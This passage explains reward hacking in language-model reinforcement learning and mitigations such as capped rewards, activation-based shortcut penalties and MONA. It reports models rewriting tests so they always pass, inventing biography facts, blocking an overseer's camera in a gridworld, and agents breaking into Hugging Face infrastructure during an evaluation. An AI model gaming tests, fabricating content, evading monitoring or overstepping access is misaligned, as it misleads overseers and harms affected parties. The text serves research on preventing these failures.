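Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar pattern in two other small models that had permission to rewrite their tests. The models tried to cheat from the start, but their own programs failed the tests they wrote. They then tried to solve problems honestly for about 15 steps. When that brought little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that always passed. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did. Limiting how many correct responses could contribute to each update made both models return to cheating sooner.

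This remedy can't stop an exploit on problems the model can't solve, which are often the ones a developer most wants to train on. It also never makes B's multiplier negative, because a passing program can't score below the group average when rewards are 0 or 1.

### Bounded and reshaped rewards

Many exploits of a reward model work by earning an unusually high score, so limiting the score can help. If the developer caps scores at 2, A and B both get a GRPO multiplier of 1 instead of 0.47 and 1.41. Passing the scores through a sigmoid, which flattens high values gradually, gives multipliers of 0.75 and 1.23. Like rank-based advantages, both methods limit the damage from a greatly inflated score.

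If the reward model scores response B above response A, applying a non-decreasing function to the reward can't put B below A. Bounding the reward also doesn't help with a verifier, because an exploit that passes already gets the maximum reward of 1.

A cap also doesn't prevent cheating below it. In another environment, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies. The reward combined the number of factual claims, capped at 15 and given double weight, with the share of claims that were true and the quality of the writing. The model learned to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of true claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11. A detail score of 0.30 corresponds to four or five claims, so the model could gain a lot before reaching the cap. No run removed the cap, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have invented more without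 it.

Using a more capable judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier biographies stopped the hacking in this environment. The share of true claims reached 0.32, compared with 0.49 for training with equal weights and no judge. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention they tried fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful reward design.

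Reshaping can also bring in new information about each response. Wu and Tang give every response a "shortcut score" based on the model's activations. They took 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, where one sentence in each pair expressed taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other didn't, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction. The score measures how far a response's activations point that way. One version of their method then changes the reward to

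$$r'_i=r_i-\alpha\max(z_i,0)$$

where $z_i$ is the score standardised within the group and $\alpha$ is 2. GRPO computes its advantages from the new rewards. The penalty applies only to above-average scores, so a response can't earn a bonus for an especially low one.

On the paper's reward scale, a program that passes gets 3.5 and one that only compiles gets 0.5. If B has a shortcut score of 1 and the others have 0, B's standardised score is 1.73 and its reward drops from 3.5 to 0.04. The advantages are then 1.72 for A, −0.80 for B and −0.46 for C and D.

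If the penalty were applied after normalisation instead of before, the group mean would still count B as a success. A's advantage would stay at 1, and the four advantages would no longer sum to zero.

Wu and Tang report that the method suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations during generation. The score separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction after comparing it with two others on the same kind of hack, so it may work less well on other kinds.

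Standardising shortcut scores within a group also penalises some honest responses when the group contains no hacks, because some will still score above average. A floor on the standard deviation limits this when the scores are close. If every response is a hack, the rewards are equal and the scores similar, so the penalty does not consistently discourage hacking. No version of the method can stop an exploit that does not raise the shortcut score.

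### Removing later rewards from the multiplier

Some hacks take several steps, with an early step setting up an exploit that yields reward later. *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses these by changing which rewards each step's multiplier includes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the multiplier for step $i$ of $T$ includes that step's reward and every later one. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval $a_i$, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will turn out to be, made without seeing the outcome:

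$$w_i^{\text{ordinary}}=r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T-b_i,\qquad w_i^{\text{MONA}}=r_i+a_i-b_i$$

Leaving out the rewards that come before a step only reduces noise, but leaving out those that come after it changes the expected gradient, so training no longer reinforces the step for what it makes possible later.

Suppose the model first writes tests for the median function and then writes a program that must pass them. Thorough and trivial tests are both valid, so either kind earns 1 for the first step. The program then earns 0.5 on average against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. If the model writes both kinds equally often, the average total is 1.75. Ordinary training therefore gives trivial tests a multiplier of +0.25 and thorough ones −0.25. If the overseer approves of both kinds equally, MONA gives both a multiplier of zero. The model may still write trivial tests, but training doesn't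 make them more common, even if the overseer never notices the problem. An overseer who values thorough tests can reinforce them by giving them more approval.

Process rewards alone don't achieve this, because ordinary training still adds later rewards to each step's score. GRPO with one advantage for a whole conversation would also include later rewards, so each step needs its own advantage. Similarly, a judge providing preference pairs or binary labels would have to assess each step before learning how it turned out.

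The paper's three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Wrote overly simple tests and poor programs | Earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Let nationality influence the decision | Reached about the best score possible without using nationality |
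| Push one box into a hole in a gridworld watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the first two tasks, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards for each step, so the improvement came from the shorter horizon rather than better supervision. However, these tasks had only two steps and were designed to make multi-step hacking possible. The gridworld allowed longer sequences but used a simple tabular agent.

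Approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In a variant of the loan task, approval depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. Nationality soon influenced the decisions again, because a summary that passed it on led to a better outcome and so earned more approval.

MONA can't stop a hack that needs only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which is what B does. Under MONA, a model can still learn to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. Dividing a task into smaller steps turns more hacks into multi-step ones, but the overseer then has to evaluate each step reliably.

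How much capability MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If approval equals the true future value of each step under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. With a weaker overseer, the model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. In the gridworld experiment, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the approval was noisy, but the hack returned when the horizon was too long.

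In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for existing systems because developers could probably still detect and fix hacks before they did serious harm. That assumption looks weaker after a 2026 incident, cited by Wong and colleagues, in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues note that reward hacking is one suggested explanation.
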